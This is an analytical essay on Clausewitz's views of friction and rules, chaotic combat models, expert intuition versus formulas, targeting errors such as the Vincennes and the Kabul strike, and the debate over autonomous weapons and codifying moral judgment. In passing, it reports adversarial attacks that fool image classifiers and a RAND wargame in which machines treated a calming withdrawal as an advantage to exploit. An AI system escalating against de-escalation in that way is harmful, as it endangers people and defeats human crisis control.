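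Clausewitz calls courage, fear, hatred and ambition moral forces. They influence every fight but can't be counted like guns, and they vary between people and in the same person from day to day. He thought they were still somewhat regular. Everyone knows from experience how a surprise or an attack from behind affects troops, and that soldiers are bolder when they pursue than when they flee. A theory of war has to include these regularities, although it can't measure them exactly. In *Concluding Remarks, Book 1*, he calls danger, exertion, poor information and friction in the narrow sense, taken together, "general friction". American officers now usually call it "fog and friction".

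### Against the geometers

Some military writers of Clausewitz's time hoped to make war calculable. Clausewitz criticises an unnamed "ingenious author", usually identified as the Prussian writer Heinrich Dietrich von Bülow. Bülow built his system on the base, the territory from which an army draws its supplies. He drew lines from the two ends of the base to the army's objective and judged the operation by the angle at which they met, which he wanted to be at least 90 degrees. If the base is 100 kilometres wide and the objective lies straight ahead of its middle, the angle is 90 degrees at a distance of 50 kilometres, which passes the test, and about 53 degrees at 100 kilometres, which fails. The result does not depend on who is in command or what the enemy does.

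Clausewitz agreed that an army needs a base, but he argued that Bülow left out something important each time he simplified the idea. Bülow used the base to represent supplies, reinforcements and a safe retreat, then used its length to represent the base, and an angle to represent the length. Clausewitz also rejected the rival principle of interior lines, usually associated with the Swiss writer Antoine-Henri Jomini, which favours a central position from which an army can strike separated opponents in turn. He criticised writers who reduced victory to superior numbers too. He argued that all these theorists looked for fixed quantities where everything varies, considered only material things, and treated war as something one side does alone.

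A more careful system could avoid some of these faults by using ranges instead of fixed values and allowing for the enemy's likely replies. Clausewitz's broader objection would still apply, because even an elaborate theory will not cover every case, and a commander will then have to rely on his own talent. He therefore thought theory should train a commander's judgment before the battle, as a good tutor develops a young man's mind but does not lead him by the hand for the rest of his life. An architect can look up a formula for the strength of a pier and apply it almost mechanically, but a commander can't stop to consult a book while the situation keeps changing, so he has to absorb what he knows completely enough to decide at any moment.

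The talent he had in mind is *coup d'oeil*, French for a glance. Clausewitz defines it as the rapid discovery of a truth that an ordinary mind would miss, or would see only after long reflection. The phrase originally meant judging space and time by eye, and he extended it to all good decisions made in the moment of action, such as finding the right point to attack. It is of little use without resolution, the courage to accept responsibility for acting on what one has seen.

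Yet even here Clausewitz resorts to rules. New impressions constantly shake a commander's confidence, so he tells commanders to keep to their first opinion in all doubtful cases until a clear conviction forces them to give it up. He advises inexperienced officers to lean towards hope and away from fear, to offset the common readiness to believe bad news. Both rules crudely correct errors that people predictably make under stress. He recommends them because the situation is uncertain, and later writers cite that same uncertainty as the reason rules fail.

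### Law, principle, rule and method

Clausewitz discusses rules most fully in a chapter on "methodicism", the practice of acting by set methods. He begins with law, the strictest guide to action, and says that war is too varied to have any laws. A principle keeps the spirit of a law but leaves people to judge when it applies. One of his principles is not to use cavalry against unbroken infantry except in an emergency. "Rule" can mean the same as "principle", but he also uses it for an inference from a visible sign. For example, an enemy who starts hitching up his guns in the middle of a fight is probably about to withdraw, so that is the time to attack harder. Regulations fix the details of drill and field service.

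A method, the last item in the ranking, is a standard way of doing a recurring task, chosen because it suits the most probable cases. Clausewitz accepts that it will sometimes be wrong, because a commander often can't learn the particular circumstances, or has no time to respond to them all, and so has to base his arrangements on what is general and probable. Repetition also makes troops quicker and more precise, which reduces friction.

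This reasoning holds only when the person judging can tell exceptions from ordinary cases well enough to improve on routine, and bad information makes that harder. Suppose, with invented figures, that a standard drill is right in 80 cases out of 100 and wrong in the other 20. An officer who always follows the drill gets 80 right. Another officer uses his judgment and recognises half of the 20 exceptions, but mistakes one ordinary case in five for an exception. He gets 10 exceptions and 64 ordinary cases right, a total of 74, which is worse than following the drill. If he mistook only one ordinary case in ten, he would get 82 right.

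Clausewitz thought that methods became more necessary further down the ranks. An army has many junior officers and can't count on all of them to have mature judgment. Methods support the judgment they do have and guard against wild ideas. At the very top, method should disappear. He compares minor events in war to a field of stalks, which a mower cuts without regard to the shape of each one, and great decisions to large trees, which a woodcutter has to study one at a time. He also says that the lower ranks need more self-sacrifice but face far easier problems of judgment, because they have fewer ends and means to consider and can see most of what they need to know. He adds that armies would be very weak if every combatant needed military genius.

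Clausewitz aims his harshest criticism of routine at generals. In 1806, at Jena and in the fighting around it, several Prussian commanders attacked in Frederick the Great's oblique order, a formation that threw an army's weight against one wing of the enemy. The formation had worked for Frederick, but warfare had changed, and the commanders ruined Prince Hohenlohe's army. Clausewitz calls this the worst stupidity to which methodicism, or reliance on routine, ever led.

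Other passages in Clausewitz give more support to defenders of the ordinary soldier. He says that distinguished service at every rank, even the lowest, takes its own kind of genius. In the chapter on friction, he says that practised tact matters more among many small and varied details than in great decisions, when a commander can ask others for advice. Junior leaders have also had to decide much more for themselves since armies gave up close formations and Moltke's ideas about initiative spread. A corporal on patrol among civilians may now face problems that Clausewitz would have reserved for the corporal's seniors, but showing this requires evidence about modern patrols, which a book published in 1832 can't provide.

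Clausewitz was also writing about how to win. He dismisses the restraints of international law as almost imperceptible and "hardly worth mentioning". His ranking of rules therefore does not establish how much discretion a soldier needs to tell fighters from civilians.

### Small differences and large effects

The historian Alan Beyerchen gave the argument a mathematical form in his 1992 article *Clausewitz, Nonlinearity, and the Unpredictability of War*. In a linear system, effects are proportional to causes, and adding up the parts gives the whole. For example, two equal weights stretch a spring twice as far as one. Nonlinear systems break at least one of these conditions. Some are also chaotic in the mathematical sense. They follow exact, non-random laws, but a tiny difference at the start grows until it makes long-range forecasts unreliable.

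Beyerchen argued that Clausewitz understood war as nonlinear long before the mathematics of nonlinearity existed. His best-known example is Clausewitz's statement that a theory of war must stay suspended between passion, chance and political reason, as if between three points of attraction. Beyerchen compared this to a pendulum swinging above three magnets. Nobody can make the pendulum repeat its path, because it can't be released twice from exactly the same place. The comparison is useful, but it doesn't show that battles are chaotic in the mathematical sense. Analysts who model combat have come closer to showing how battles might be chaotic in this sense.

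The simplest such model comes from the British engineer Frederick Lanchester, who assumed that each soldier still fighting puts enemies out of action at a constant rate. Atkinson, Kress and MacKay write his square law as two equations, in which B and R are the current strengths of Blue and Red, and b and r are the rates at which one Blue soldier and one Red soldier remove opponents:

dB/dt = −rR and dR/dt = −bB

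Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that bB² − rR² stays constant throughout the battle. If the two sides are equally effective, b and r are equal, so B² − R² is also constant. If Blue starts with 1,000 soldiers and Red with 800, that constant is 1,000,000 − 640,000 = 360,000. When Red has nobody left, Blue has √360,000 = 600 survivors. Blue loses only 400 soldiers to destroy 800 because it inflicts losses faster from the start and its advantage grows as Red shrinks.

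The model is easy to predict. If Blue starts with 1,010 soldiers, it ends with about 617, and extra soldiers always help.

Red now has a reserve of 250 soldiers, and Blue has none. Red's commander counts his soldiers once an hour and sends in the whole reserve the first time he has 600 or fewer. In this simplified example, every five soldiers put one opponent out of action per hour, based on the numbers at the start of that hour. Whichever side is larger once the reserve has joined wins.

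| Blue starts with | Red after one hour | Reserve joins after | Blue's strength then | Red's strength then | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 960 | 608 | two hours | 678 | 698 | Red |
| 990 | 602 | two hours | 710 | 686 | Blue |
| 1,000 | 600 | one hour | 840 | 850 | Red |
| 1,020 | 596 | one hour | 860 | 846 | Blue |

Blue wins with 990 soldiers but loses with 1,000. The ten extra soldiers inflict just enough additional losses in the first hour to bring Red down to 600, so Red commits its reserve an hour earlier, while the reserve can still turn the battle.

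Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa (1991), in *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models*, studied this kind of effect for RAND, an American research organisation. They used a simple computer model in which the sides decide whether to reinforce according to the state of the battle. They called a result non-monotonic if adding capability to one side left that side worse off. Such results were widespread, and they traced them to mathematical chaos. The model has no random element, so the same starting numbers always produce the same winner. Yet if one side starts with 450 soldiers, the winner changes back and forth many times as the other side's starting number rises from 700 to 1,800. If the smaller side starts with 900, the larger one begins to win at about 2,800 and keeps winning as its numbers rise. Dewar and his colleagues also showed that larger and more complex models can produce non-monotonic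 results.

This matters to people who use models to choose between weapons. A later journal article, *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models* (1997), points out that many modellers give up on predicting a battle's outcome but still claim to show which of two forces is better. That comparison assumes that adding combat power never makes the modelled result worse.

It is less clear how much of this happens in real battles. Palmore, who has studied instability in combat simulations, identifies chaos in the computation itself as one cause, so a reversal in a simulation's outcome may not correspond to anything in a real battle. The Dupuy Institute, which collects data on historical battles, found little support for Lanchester's reasoning that modern weapons had changed how numbers affect losses. The relationship looks much the same in battles from 1600 to 1900 as in those from 1904 to 1991.

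Changes to the RAND model also removed much of the instability. When analysts let its inputs vary at random by a few per cent, as they would on any battlefield, most of the sharp flips disappeared and the probability of winning rose more smoothly with strength. Part of the instability had come from poor decision rules. Huber and Tolk found in 1994 that the flips largely disappeared when they replaced fixed thresholds with rules that took the mission into account.

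### Friction and better technology

Watts, a retired US Air Force officer who had led part of the Air Force's study of the 1991 Gulf War, thought some American officers in the 1990s were wrong to expect that future commanders would see and understand everything on the battlefield. Better sensors and faster computers might eliminate friction if it were mainly a shortage of information. But Watts found no appreciable difference in scope or magnitude between the friction the winning side experienced in the Gulf War and what the Germans experienced when they overran France in May 1940, despite fifty years of new technology. He also based arguments on the persistence of strategic surprise, the way information is scattered among many people, and evolutionary biology.

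Watts regards everyone involved in a war, from states to single combatants, as complex and adaptive, which means that they change their behaviour in response to each other. He concludes that theories of war can at best make what the economist Friedrich Hayek called pattern predictions, which forecast the general features of a war but not the particular events.

Two wars are a small sample, and Watts had no settled way to measure friction. After discussions with Beyerchen, he proposed measuring it by how long each side takes to decide or by how many workable options each side has. By either measure, technology could give one side a large advantage while leaving both with plenty of friction. Watts allows for this, since he supposes that better technology gives its owner more options or the enemy fewer. He argues against people who expect friction to vanish, and his argument is compatible with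 machines making many decisions.

Some writers expect automation to add friction. Hughes (2020), a US Air Force pilot, writes in *Fog, Friction, and Thinking Machines* that he has seen cockpits become easier to use while commanders demanded more of the people in them. He cites a RAND wargame in which players withdrew forces to calm a crisis and machines tended to treat the withdrawal as an advantage to exploit. He also expects enemies to deceive machines, and mentions engineers who used a little paint to make an algorithm classify a toy-sized turtle as a rifle. His examples of machine error are now old, but the expectation that an enemy will search for such errors does not depend on them. It follows from Clausewitz's point that opponents react.

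But Hughes also says that very fast missiles may leave people so little time that their approval becomes a foregone conclusion. Lack of time, which was one of Clausewitz's reasons for relying on routine, is now a reason to automate.

### From chaos to a human decider

Unpredictable events defeat plans that fix actions in advance, such as the detailed order to put one platoon in the mill and another in the orchard. A procedure can instead make the action depend on what happens. "If the bridge is down, search for a ford within five kilometres and hold the nearest usable one" would have covered the destroyed bridge without its author needing to know whether or when the bridge would fall. Clausewitz says that of all human activities war most resembles a gambling game, but a gambler can follow a sound betting procedure without knowing the next card.

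Having no instruction for a situation is a different problem from being unable to predict it. In the example of Red's reserve, the outcome is hard to forecast although nothing new ever happens. Enemy soldiers who try to surrender to an uncrewed aircraft may be in plain view and doing something simple, but its operators may have no instruction that covers it. The claim that no rulebook can be complete concerns cases like the surrender. The mathematics of chaos gives this claim little support, because a system can be chaotic even if only a few situations are possible in it.

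Chaos also limits human forecasters. Blue's commander would need almost exact figures for both sides, and for the point at which Red sends its reserve, to know that he would do better with 990 soldiers than with 1,000. A computer could work out the answer from those figures faster than he could, and without them he couldn't tell from a quick glance at the battlefield. He could watch the fight and adjust, which is an advantage over a fixed plan, but a procedure that takes in new reports has the same advantage.

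An enemy can learn and exploit a general's habits as well as a rule, as happened with the oblique order at Jena. His ability to adapt is therefore a weaker argument for human judgment than it seems. A rule can also include chance. If an officer's rule is to pick each day's patrol route by rolling dice, an enemy who knows the rule still can't tell where the patrol will go.

Chaos is therefore a reason to leave decisions to a person only if three further conditions hold. The person must have relevant information that the procedure lacks, as the company commander did at the ford. She must also use it better than the best available procedure would in the same time. In the earlier figures, the officer who spotted half of the exceptions still did worse than the drill because he saw too many that weren't there. Finally, the benefit of her better decisions must outweigh the harm to neighbouring units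 that were relying on her to act as expected.

Even if fixed rules can't cover every case in war, an army might do best with a procedure for ordinary cases and a person for the rest. Someone or something must then recognise which cases are unusual. Whether a machine that learns from examples can do this under battlefield conditions is a separate question, as is the reliability of expert intuition, the modern name for much of what Clausewitz meant by *coup d'oeil*. He expected few people to have it, and he thought that fear distorted what soldiers near the danger saw and reported.

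## How well do people judge in combat?

Experienced people can judge quickly and well when a task gives them regular cues and quick feedback. Some combat tasks, such as choosing cover or moving a platoon under fire, offer both. Deciding whether an approaching car or aircraft is hostile often offers neither, and some notorious American mistakes have come from such decisions. Researchers know far more about how firefighters, chess players and psychologists judge than about how soldiers judge in battle, so both sides of the debate over machines in war argue partly by analogy.

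### What Klein learned from firefighters

The US Army funded the research that gave Clausewitz's *coup d'oeil* a modern explanation. In 1985 the psychologist Gary Klein began studying how people decide when they have very little time and lives are at stake, and he chose fire commanders as his subjects. ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025) reports that the fire chief in his first interview told him he didn't make decisions.

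*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) describes interviews with 26 fire officers, who had an average of 23 years' experience, about 32 incidents. The officers recounted each incident from beginning to end, and the interviewers identified a total of 156 points at which an officer could have acted differently. At 127 of these points, the officer had recognised a familiar kind of situation and done what usually works in it. At 11, he had to invent a response. He compared options at only 18, and 8 of those came from a week-long fire at an oil pumping station, which was outside the local firefighters' experience. The officers made 132 of the 156 decisions in less than a minute each.

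A fire officer led his men into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the centre of the fire. The water had less effect than he expected, and the house was very hot but strangely quiet. He had no idea what was wrong, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement. He credited a sixth sense, but the researchers thought he had noticed that the heat, the sound and the effect of the water didn't fit together as they normally do.

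Klein called his explanation the recognition-primed decision model and set out its steps in *Making Decisions in Natural Environments* (1997). A commander who recognises a type of situation knows what to expect next, which signs to watch, which goals are realistic and how people usually respond. In an easy case, she responds that way. If something surprises her, she looks for a story that explains all the signs. If she isn't sure the usual response will work, she imagines carrying it out, changes it where she foresees trouble, and moves on to the next most typical response only if she can't fix the first. She accepts the first workable plan rather than looking for the best one. The company commander whose bridge has fallen might picture moving to the ford, realise that her vehicles would have to cross open ground, and send them behind the embankment instead.

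The firefighting study is also relevant to the claim that rules can't settle every case. "If the roof is about to collapse, get out" is a sound rule, but useless to anyone who can't tell when a roof is about to collapse. Klein and colleagues looked for rules that a complete novice could safely follow and found none. But they had asked for challenging or unusual incidents, and routine fires might have yielded some such rules.

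Researchers found that people in the armed forces also often decide by recognition. On Aegis cruisers, US Navy warships with a computerised air-defence system, officers in real incidents compared options less than 5 per cent of the time. Klein reports that in studies of several other groups, including tank platoon leaders and brigade planners, experienced people made between 50 and 95 per cent of their decisions by recognition.

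These figures describe how experts decide but don't measure how often they are right. Klein and colleagues did not aim to judge whether the fire officers' decisions were correct, and they noticed errors in some incidents. They also relied on the officers' memories and did not formally check whether two people would classify a decision the same way. In later research, Klein treats experts' strategies as the standard of good performance because many field tasks have no agreed right answer. Using that standard makes it hard to discover when the experts are wrong.

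Chess allowed a better test. Sixteen skilled players thought aloud about four positions each, and the researchers recorded the first move they mentioned for each one. Of the 124 legal moves, grandmasters had judged 20 worth playing, about one in six. The players' first move was one of those 20 in 41 of 64 cases, almost two in three. This result may not apply to combat, because a chess player can see the whole board and learns from every game he loses.

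### Formulas against clinicians

Other research is less favorable to experts. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies of predictions such as how well students would do in training or whether prisoners on parole would reoffend. Each study compared professionals' judgment with a statistical rule that combined facts by formula. In all but one, the rule did about as well as the professionals or better.

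William Grove and colleagues pooled the results of 136 studies comparing human judges with formulas in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000). The formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, the formulas were clearly more accurate in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies and the judges in 6 to 16 per cent. The two did about equally well in the rest. The formulas kept their advantage over experienced judges, and clinicians did worse relative to the formulas when they had interview material.

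The studies dealt with health and human behaviour, not combat. People also framed the question and collected the facts before applying the formula, so the studies did not test whether a formula could detect an unexpected warning sign, such as a burning house being too quiet.

Meehl recognised this limit. If a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, someone who learns that he has just broken his leg should overrule the formula. But people treat too many cases as exceptions, like the officer in the earlier invented example who did worse than the drill.

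### When intuition deserves trust

Klein later worked with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his research on errors in intuitive judgment. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on when to trust an expert's intuition. The setting must be regular enough for its cues to predict what will happen, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Confidence is a poor guide, because people can feel just as sure when neither condition holds. Where cues are only weakly informative, a formula tends to do better than an expert because it uses them the same way every time.

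Kahneman and Klein allowed for uncertainty, and named poker and warfare as settings where luck matters a great deal but a good move still reliably improves the odds. They also thought a professional could have skill at some parts of a job and none at others. The table applies their two conditions to several combat tasks. Its entries are rough estimates based on what each task involves, not measurements.

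| Task | Do the cues predict well? | Does the person soon learn the truth? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing cover or a route under fire | Mostly | Usually |
| Spotting a buried bomb on a familiar road | Until the enemy changes methods | Sometimes |
| Deciding whether a car nearing a checkpoint is attacking | Weakly, since most alarming drivers are harmless | Not if the driver turns away |
| Identifying an unknown aircraft from a warship | Weakly, when the signals conflict | Seldom, outside exercises |
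| Estimating civilian harm from a distant strike | Partly | Often late or never |
| Recognising a nuclear attack | Nobody knows | No |

By this reasoning, soldiers are most likely to develop sound intuition about fighting and surviving, and less likely to develop it about whether someone is a lawful target. Simulators can supply some of the missing feedback, but a crew that practises mostly on hostile aircraft may learn to expect them. The lack of feedback also makes it harder to replace the soldier with a statistical rule, because building one takes many past cases with known outcomes.

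Klein thought people should compare options when they have plenty of time, must justify their choice to others, or need the best option rather than just a workable one. Staff who plan an air strike days ahead are often in all three situations, and an experienced officer's feeling that a target looks right is then a poor substitute for comparing the alternatives.

### Two officers who held back

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow when the Soviet satellite warning system reported an American missile launch, followed by four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He also admitted he had not been certain. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had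 caused the false alarm.

Petrov could not have learned from experience what a nuclear attack looked like on his screens. He reasoned from what he knew about nuclear strategy and about an unreliable system, so his case is closer to Meehl's broken leg than to Klein's fire officers. A programmer could have written some of that reasoning into a rule, such as "treat fewer than ten launches as doubtful until radar confirms them", but only if they had foreseen the problem. Petrov's job was to report, not to order retaliation, though popular accounts sometimes overstate his power. His superiors might have caught the error, but they would have had only minutes to do so.

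In April 2003, Lieutenant Colonel Chris Hughes was leading American soldiers through the Iraqi city of Najaf to meet Grand Ayatollah Ali al-Sistani, the country's leading Shia cleric, when an angry crowd blocked the road. The crowd apparently believed that the soldiers had come to seize Sistani or attack the nearby shrine of Imam Ali. Hughes told his men to smile, kneel and point their weapons at the ground. He then had them withdraw, and nobody opened fire.

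Hughes saw that the crowd was protecting something and found a gesture they could understand without speaking his language. The crowd had reason to believe the soldiers because they were visibly giving up some of their own safety. A machine that read the crowd correctly would have had trouble sending the same message, because it would have had no life to risk.

### The Vincennes and the Kabul strike

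On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew had only minutes to identify an aircraft from an airfield that military planes also used. Crew members reported that it was descending, although the ship's Aegis system had recorded it climbing. Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, cites an analysis that blames confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. The captain had tentatively decided that the aircraft was hostile, and he disregarded the possibility that it was civilian, though crew members raised it more than once.

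Researchers found that officers on ships of the Vincennes's class decided mainly by recognition. The Vincennes's captain and the fire officer in the burning house both met signs that didn't fit the situation they had assumed, but only the fire officer acted on the mismatch. But he could feel the heat himself, while the captain depended on what his crew told him, some of which was false.

On 29 August 2021, during the American evacuation of Kabul, a US drone strike on a white Toyota killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and many Afghans at the airport. The Toyota's driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for a nutrition charity based in California. The Air Force general who investigated the strike blamed confirmation bias, according to Heller. The military expected an attack from a car of that make and model at that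 location, and the drone's operators disregarded contrary evidence, such as people moving around unexpectedly in the compound. Unlike the captain of the Vincennes, the operators weren't in the line of fire, and American forces had watched the car for hours. Keeping people out of danger and giving them more time evidently isn't enough to prevent this kind of error.

The strike also resembles a hypothetical case from RAND that Heller describes. A commander has credible intelligence that enemy officials are travelling in a white jeep with a black roof. He destroys such a jeep and kills civilians, because he never asked how many cars in the area looked the same. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose one of 1,000 similar cars in a city carries a bomb, and that a bomber's car behaves suspiciously 90 per cent of the time and an innocent car 2 per cent. About 20 innocent cars will look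 suspicious, so a suspicious car has only about a 4 per cent chance of carrying the bomb. Software could do this calculation instantly, but someone would still have to supply realistic figures.

### Anger, fear and soldiers who don't fire

These four cases became famous because they went unusually well or badly, so they can't show how often soldiers judge well. A US Army mental health team came closer to measuring soldiers' attitudes and conduct in 2006, when it surveyed more than 1,300 soldiers and nearly 450 marines in Iraq. Only 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the marines agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. When asked about reporting a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant, 55 per cent of the soldiers and 40 per cent of the marines said they would do it. About 10 per cent admitted mistreating civilians by damaging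 property or hitting or kicking someone unnecessarily. People with high levels of anger or symptoms of mental illness were more likely to admit it.

The survey doesn't give a rate of unlawful killing, and some respondents probably hid what they had done. It focused on combat units, so its figures may not hold for the whole force. Even so, far more respondents rejected the statement about dignity and respect than admitted to abuse. Discipline, fear of punishment or personal restraint may have kept many of those who rejected it from acting on their attitudes.

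Some writers believe that soldiers are naturally reluctant to kill, which would give civilians and enemies some protection that a machine might not. They often cite the US Army historian S. L. A. Marshall, who claimed in *Men Against Fire* (1947) that only 15 to 25 per cent of American infantrymen in the Second World War fired their weapons in a typical engagement. He said he based this on group interviews with hundreds of infantry companies soon after they had fought.

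The historian Roger Spiller challenged this in 1988. He found no sign in Marshall's surviving notebooks that Marshall had counted who fired. An assistant who had accompanied Marshall to interviews could not remember him asking who had fired, and Marshall had given inconsistent figures for the number of companies he interviewed. Some soldiers don't fire, but they may have no target, want to stay hidden or be too frightened to raise their heads, so even an accurate count would be weak evidence of mercy.

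### Machines without fear

In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) and related papers, the American roboticist Ronald Arkin used the 2006 survey as evidence that robots could eventually behave better than soldiers, though he didn't claim they would be perfect. He argued that a robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure who someone is. It also feels no anger or panic, and its designers could stop it from clinging to an early impression as the captain of the Vincennes did. Arkin thought that a robot working alongside soldiers might also report abuses, and that its presence might discourage them.

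Arkin's point about self-preservation is persuasive as long as armies are willing to lose the robot. A commander who has few robots, or uses them to guard his troops, may want them to shoot sooner. Removing anger should prevent some abuse, but it would not have prevented the Kabul strike if a machine had started with the operators' expectations about the car. A machine can correct a false impression only if it can recognise evidence against it.

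Heller goes further and accuses critics of autonomous weapons of comparing machines with an ideal soldier, who sees accurately, reasons well and controls his emotions. In a Human Rights Watch example he discusses, children play with toy guns near a soldier while their frightened mother looks on. Heller accepts that, if the guns look real, a person is better able than a machine to tell that the children are playing. He then makes the example more like combat. The soldier is a new recruit who hasn't slept for thirty-six hours and has recently seen a friend die, the boys are fifteen, and there is fighting all around them. Heller argues that this soldier may fail to judge correctly even though he is able to.

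Heller supports this with experiments. In one, operators of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system watched aircraft on a screen and decided whether to attack them. Misleading information caused more errors when it came early, because the operators gave too little weight to what they learned later. In another, students were more likely to mistake a harmless object for a gun if they were holding a gun themselves. American military cadets more often mistook tools for guns after seeing pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing.

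Klein argued that experienced people in familiar settings often don't show the biases that psychologists find in the laboratory. That may weaken the evidence from students, but it is a less convincing objection to the Patriot experiment, which tested trained operators on a task close to their own. None of these experiments compared a person with an autonomous weapon.

### The replies to Heller

In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic deny that the critics' case depends on an ideal human. They accept that soldiers are flawed but object to handing killing over to a machine that can't understand what a human life is worth. They also accuse Heller of idealising machines. He supported his claims about object recognition with one company's figure of 94.78 per cent accuracy and another's of nearly 95 per cent. The second figure came from a promotional video for a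 system that detects concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls and hotels.

A high accuracy figure can mislead even when it is true. Suppose one person in a hundred is armed, and a detector correctly classifies 95 per cent of both armed and unarmed people. It will flag about five unarmed people for every armed one. The detector may also do worse in war, where smoke and camouflage make people harder to see and the enemy is trying to fool it.

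Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, accepts that companies exaggerate. He claims only that a state may use an autonomous weapon where it complies with the law at least as well as soldiers do, and that the state must prove this. He thinks machines may soon pass that test in some air and naval combat, but that in close urban fighting it may take decades or never happen. He also expects machines to improve faster than soldiers, since they can train for longer and an army can't safely expose recruits to a realistic fear of death. He asks what moral reason there would be to reject machines if they caused fewer civilian deaths. Schwarz and Renic would answer that the number of deaths isn't the only thing that matters. Better data would not settle that disagreement, because it is about values.

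Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, doubts that anyone can make Heller's comparison yet, because we lack statistics on how often people make targeting errors. Heller replies that psychological experiments give a useful indication and that armies have extensive data on how accurately soldiers shoot. Marksmanship matters to civilians nearby, but in the Persian Gulf and Kabul the weapons hit what the Americans had aimed at, so marksmanship wasn't the problem there.

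Bo also argues that it makes little sense to compare people with machines when armies increasingly use them together and their errors feed into each other. The Vincennes was an early example, since the ship's computer recorded the airliner's climb and the crew still reported a descent. Researchers could adapt Grove's method to this problem by giving the same cases, with known answers, to a crew, to software, and to a crew using the software, and then counting the mistakes each made. They would have to include enough civilians behaving oddly and enemies behaving normally, because errors in those cases are the most likely to kill someone.

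## Can moral judgment in war be written down as rules?

To count a soldier's or a machine's mistakes, someone must already know the right answers. An investigation can usually establish what an aircraft was, but whether it was right to fire is partly a moral question, and some philosophers hold that nobody can write rules that answer moral questions reliably. They make a good case against a complete rulebook that people could follow without judgment. Their case against machines is weaker, and they give little reason to drop particular rules such as the ban on killing prisoners, which protects people because soldiers are not allowed to weigh it against anything else.

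### Two readings of one thesis

Codifying morality means writing a decision procedure that someone can follow without further judgment. The one-line rule "Do what a wise person would do" covers every case, but it doesn't meet this definition because only a wise person can follow it.

The weaker reading of the thesis is that no finite list of rules covers every case. The stronger reading is that no procedure of any kind could give the right answers, even one too long to write down or too complex to put into words. The weaker reading could be true even if the stronger one is false. For example, nobody can list the rules by which they recognise a friend's face, but software can recognise faces by following a procedure.

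The complexity of war is a weak argument for the stronger reading. Suppose a weapon's only information is an image made of 1,000 black or white dots. There are 2 to the power of 1,000 possible images, or about 10 to the power of 301. If the right decision depends only on what the image shows, then a table pairing each image with the right decision exists mathematically, and looking up an entry is a procedure. Nobody could compile the table, because it would have far more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. If two morally different situations produced the same image, the table would fail, but so would a person who saw only the image.

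Someone who defends the stronger reading therefore has to argue that right answers depend on something no instrument can detect, that nobody could ever find the procedure, or that giving the right answer isn't enough. *Why machines cannot be moral* makes the third argument, claiming that the force of an ethical claim depends partly on the life history of the person who makes it, so a machine could manage only a shallow imitation of ethics. That is plausible for moral advice, where it matters who is speaking, but it is less clear why a life history should matter when the question is whether a truck is carrying shells or refugees.

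### Aristotle and McDowell

Aristotle gave the oldest version of the argument in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, in the fourth century BC. He compared conduct to medicine and navigation, in which practitioners have to consider what suits the occasion. He thought young people could excel at geometry but lacked practical wisdom, because it concerns particular situations, which people learn about only through experience. He said a brave man faces the right dangers, for the right reason, in the right way and at the right time, but he offered no formula for "right". He wrote that it is hard to specify in general how far someone can stray before deserving blame, and that the decision depends on perception.

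Aristotle applied the same idea to law. A legislator has to write in general terms, which sometimes produce a result the legislator would not have wanted. A fair judge then corrects the law by asking what the legislator would have said if present. Aristotle compared this to the lead ruler that builders on the island of Lesbos bent to the shape of a stone. The company commander who crosses at the ford because the bridge has fallen treats her orders in much the same way.

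All this supports the weaker reading. Medicine and navigation now rely on many written procedures and instruments, though both still need skilled people. Aristotle also held that some acts, including murder and theft, are always wrong, whatever the time or manner.

John McDowell revived the argument in his 1979 paper "Virtue and Reason". He describes a kind person as someone who reliably notices when another person's feelings call for a response, and he treats this sensitivity as a form of knowledge. He says that anyone who tried to turn such knowledge into a code, however subtly, would keep finding cases where applying the code mechanically seemed wrong (quoted in *Should We Stop Killer Robots?*, a 2015 post on the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions).

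McDowell uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein to argue that moral judgment without a code need not be arbitrary. A teacher asks a pupil to keep adding two. The pupil does so correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004 and 1,008, and insists that he is going on in the same way. The teacher can give him another rule for reading the first one, but he could misread that too. At some point, following a rule depends on people sharing a sense of what counts as the same. If this is true even of arithmetic, McDowell argues, the lack of a code does not make moral judgment less rational.

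This is a good defence of human judgment against the charge of arbitrariness, but it doesn't show that a machine couldn't match that judgment. A pocket calculator shares nothing with us, yet it adds two to 1,000 correctly every time. McDowell's claim that exceptions will always turn up rests on what seems plausible "to an unprejudiced eye", not on a proof. But nobody has yet produced a code that works without exceptions, which supports his claim.

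### The man who runs from the checkpoint

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, argues in *Moral Reasons* (1993) and later work that exceptions keep appearing because a feature can count in favour of an act in one case and against it, or not at all, in another. Borrowing a book from someone normally gives you a reason to return it to him, but not if you learn that he stole it from a library.

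Suppose a man runs from a military checkpoint. If he has just left a bag beside the queue, his running is a reason to stop him. If a shell has just landed nearby, everybody is running, and his running is no reason to suspect him. If the soldiers have shouted at people to clear the area, he is obeying them, and they should worry more about a man who stays where he is.

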